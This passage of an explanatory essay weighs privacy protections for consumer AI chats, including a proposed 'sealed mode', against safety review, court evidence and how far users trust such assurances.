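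Some services already process chats in ways designed so that their own staff can't read them. Christakis describes two in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, sends requests to servers built so that Apple can neither store nor see them. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp uses hardware that isolates the computation from the rest of the server, which is meant to prevent anyone at Meta from reading the messages. Mazi (2026) reports in *Meta Introduces Incognito Chat* that Meta has since added an incognito mode to its AI on WhatsApp, intended for sensitive subjects. Proton, which makes Proton Mail, says its chatbot *Lumo* keeps no logs and encrypts saved chats so that only the user's device can read them.

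Running the model on the user's own device removes the provider. *A Chatbot With Privacy in Mind* (Anderson, 2026) reviews Private LLM, an app that runs freely available models offline on Apple devices. These models have to fit on a phone or laptop, so their answers are generally weaker than those of the best online services. A spouse who picks up the phone may still be able to read the chat.

Christakis proposes a *Sealed Mode* for subjects such as health. Unlike most temporary chats, it could keep a user's medical history between conversations, in a separate profile the user can inspect and delete. The provider would not use the chats for advertising or, with narrow safety exceptions, for training. It would delete them quickly by default, let staff read them only in defined cases, and keep records of access for independent reviewers.

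A sealed mode could make people more candid but the training data less representative. Suppose people would have 100 conversations about addiction in complete privacy but now have 60, all in ordinary chats. A sealed mode might raise the total to 80, but if half of those took place in it, only 40 would remain in the ordinary logs. The company could still improve its usage analytics by counting how often each topic comes up in the sealed mode and publishing noisy totals. To train on the conversations, it would have to ask users to donate them, and those who agreed would probably differ from those who didn't.

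### Safety review and access for courts

Having fewer staff read chats also means fewer people can notice a danger. Supporters of safety review can point to OpenAI's report to the FBI about the Florida man who described plans to harm his ex-girlfriend. A company that can't see its chats would find it harder to spot a network of accounts committing fraud, since each message may look harmless by itself. Privacy advocates answer that people with violent or suicidal thoughts may stop asking for help if they expect to be reported to the police, and that most people whose chats staff read have done nothing wrong.

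Both have a point, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose ten in every million conversations contain a real threat, and software catches nine of them but also flags one in every thousand harmless conversations. Staff would read about 1,009 chats to find nine threats. Only about 0.1% of users' conversations would reach a person, but about 99% of those would be false alarms. Software inside a sealed system could do the first check and release only the flagged chats, much as OpenAI has proposed for its planned encryption. This would keep most of the safety benefit, though it wouldn't help with models that run offline. Users who write about violent thoughts could also still expect a person to read their chats.

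Keeping chats private can also conflict with courts' need for evidence. Industry leaders have suggested an "AI privilege", still only a proposal, which would protect some chats from disclosure much as the law protects conversations with lawyers. Supporters can argue that people already use chatbots in place of doctors, therapists and lawyers, and that the law protects conversations with those professionals because people would otherwise hold back. Opponents can argue that a chatbot has no professional duties, and that a broad privilege would hide evidence which could convict a fraudster or clear an innocent person. Deleting logs can also remove evidence. A family that sues a company over a dangerous reply may need the chat to prove what the chatbot wrote, but under a two-year limit the company might delete it before they find a lawyer.

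Christakis argues that companies should restrict their own use of chats first, because they can't credibly ask courts to treat chats as confidential while their staff and advertising systems may use them. *Heppner* supports this, since Rakoff relied partly on Anthropic's privacy policy when he found that the defendant's chats weren't confidential. A sealed service would remove that reason, but Heppner would probably still have lost his claim to attorney–client privilege because the chatbot isn't a lawyer.

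### Whether users believe the protection

These measures will make people more candid only if people know about them and trust them. Smart and colleagues asked 698 people to imagine that a non-profit wanted their medical records for research. People were more willing to share under local than central differential privacy, with an odds ratio of 1.46, which would raise a 50% rate to 59%. But how the protection was explained made no clear difference to their decisions, and some people didn't trust it. The request was imaginary, so the effect on real chats could be smaller.

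Some people also thought they were protected when they weren't. In earlier interviews, Smart and colleagues showed four people diagrams of the central version that put hackers on the same side of the privacy barrier as the raw data. Two said the barrier would keep hackers out. Smart and colleagues got better results with a simple table of who could and couldn't see the data, and people trusted the table more when it came with a short description of the method. A chatbot company could put a similar table beside the message box, with rows for staff, courts, advertisers and anyone else who uses the account.

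*What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) notes that explaining the noise may reassure the people who supply data but make others doubt the published statistics. Most users also cannot check a company's promises themselves. Proton publishes Lumo's code so that experts can inspect it, and Christakis wants independent verification of any sealed mode. A company could test whether such assurances work by offering the mode to randomly chosen accounts first and comparing how often users with and without it raise sensitive subjects. The comparison would use totals that the company's software collects with users' knowledge.
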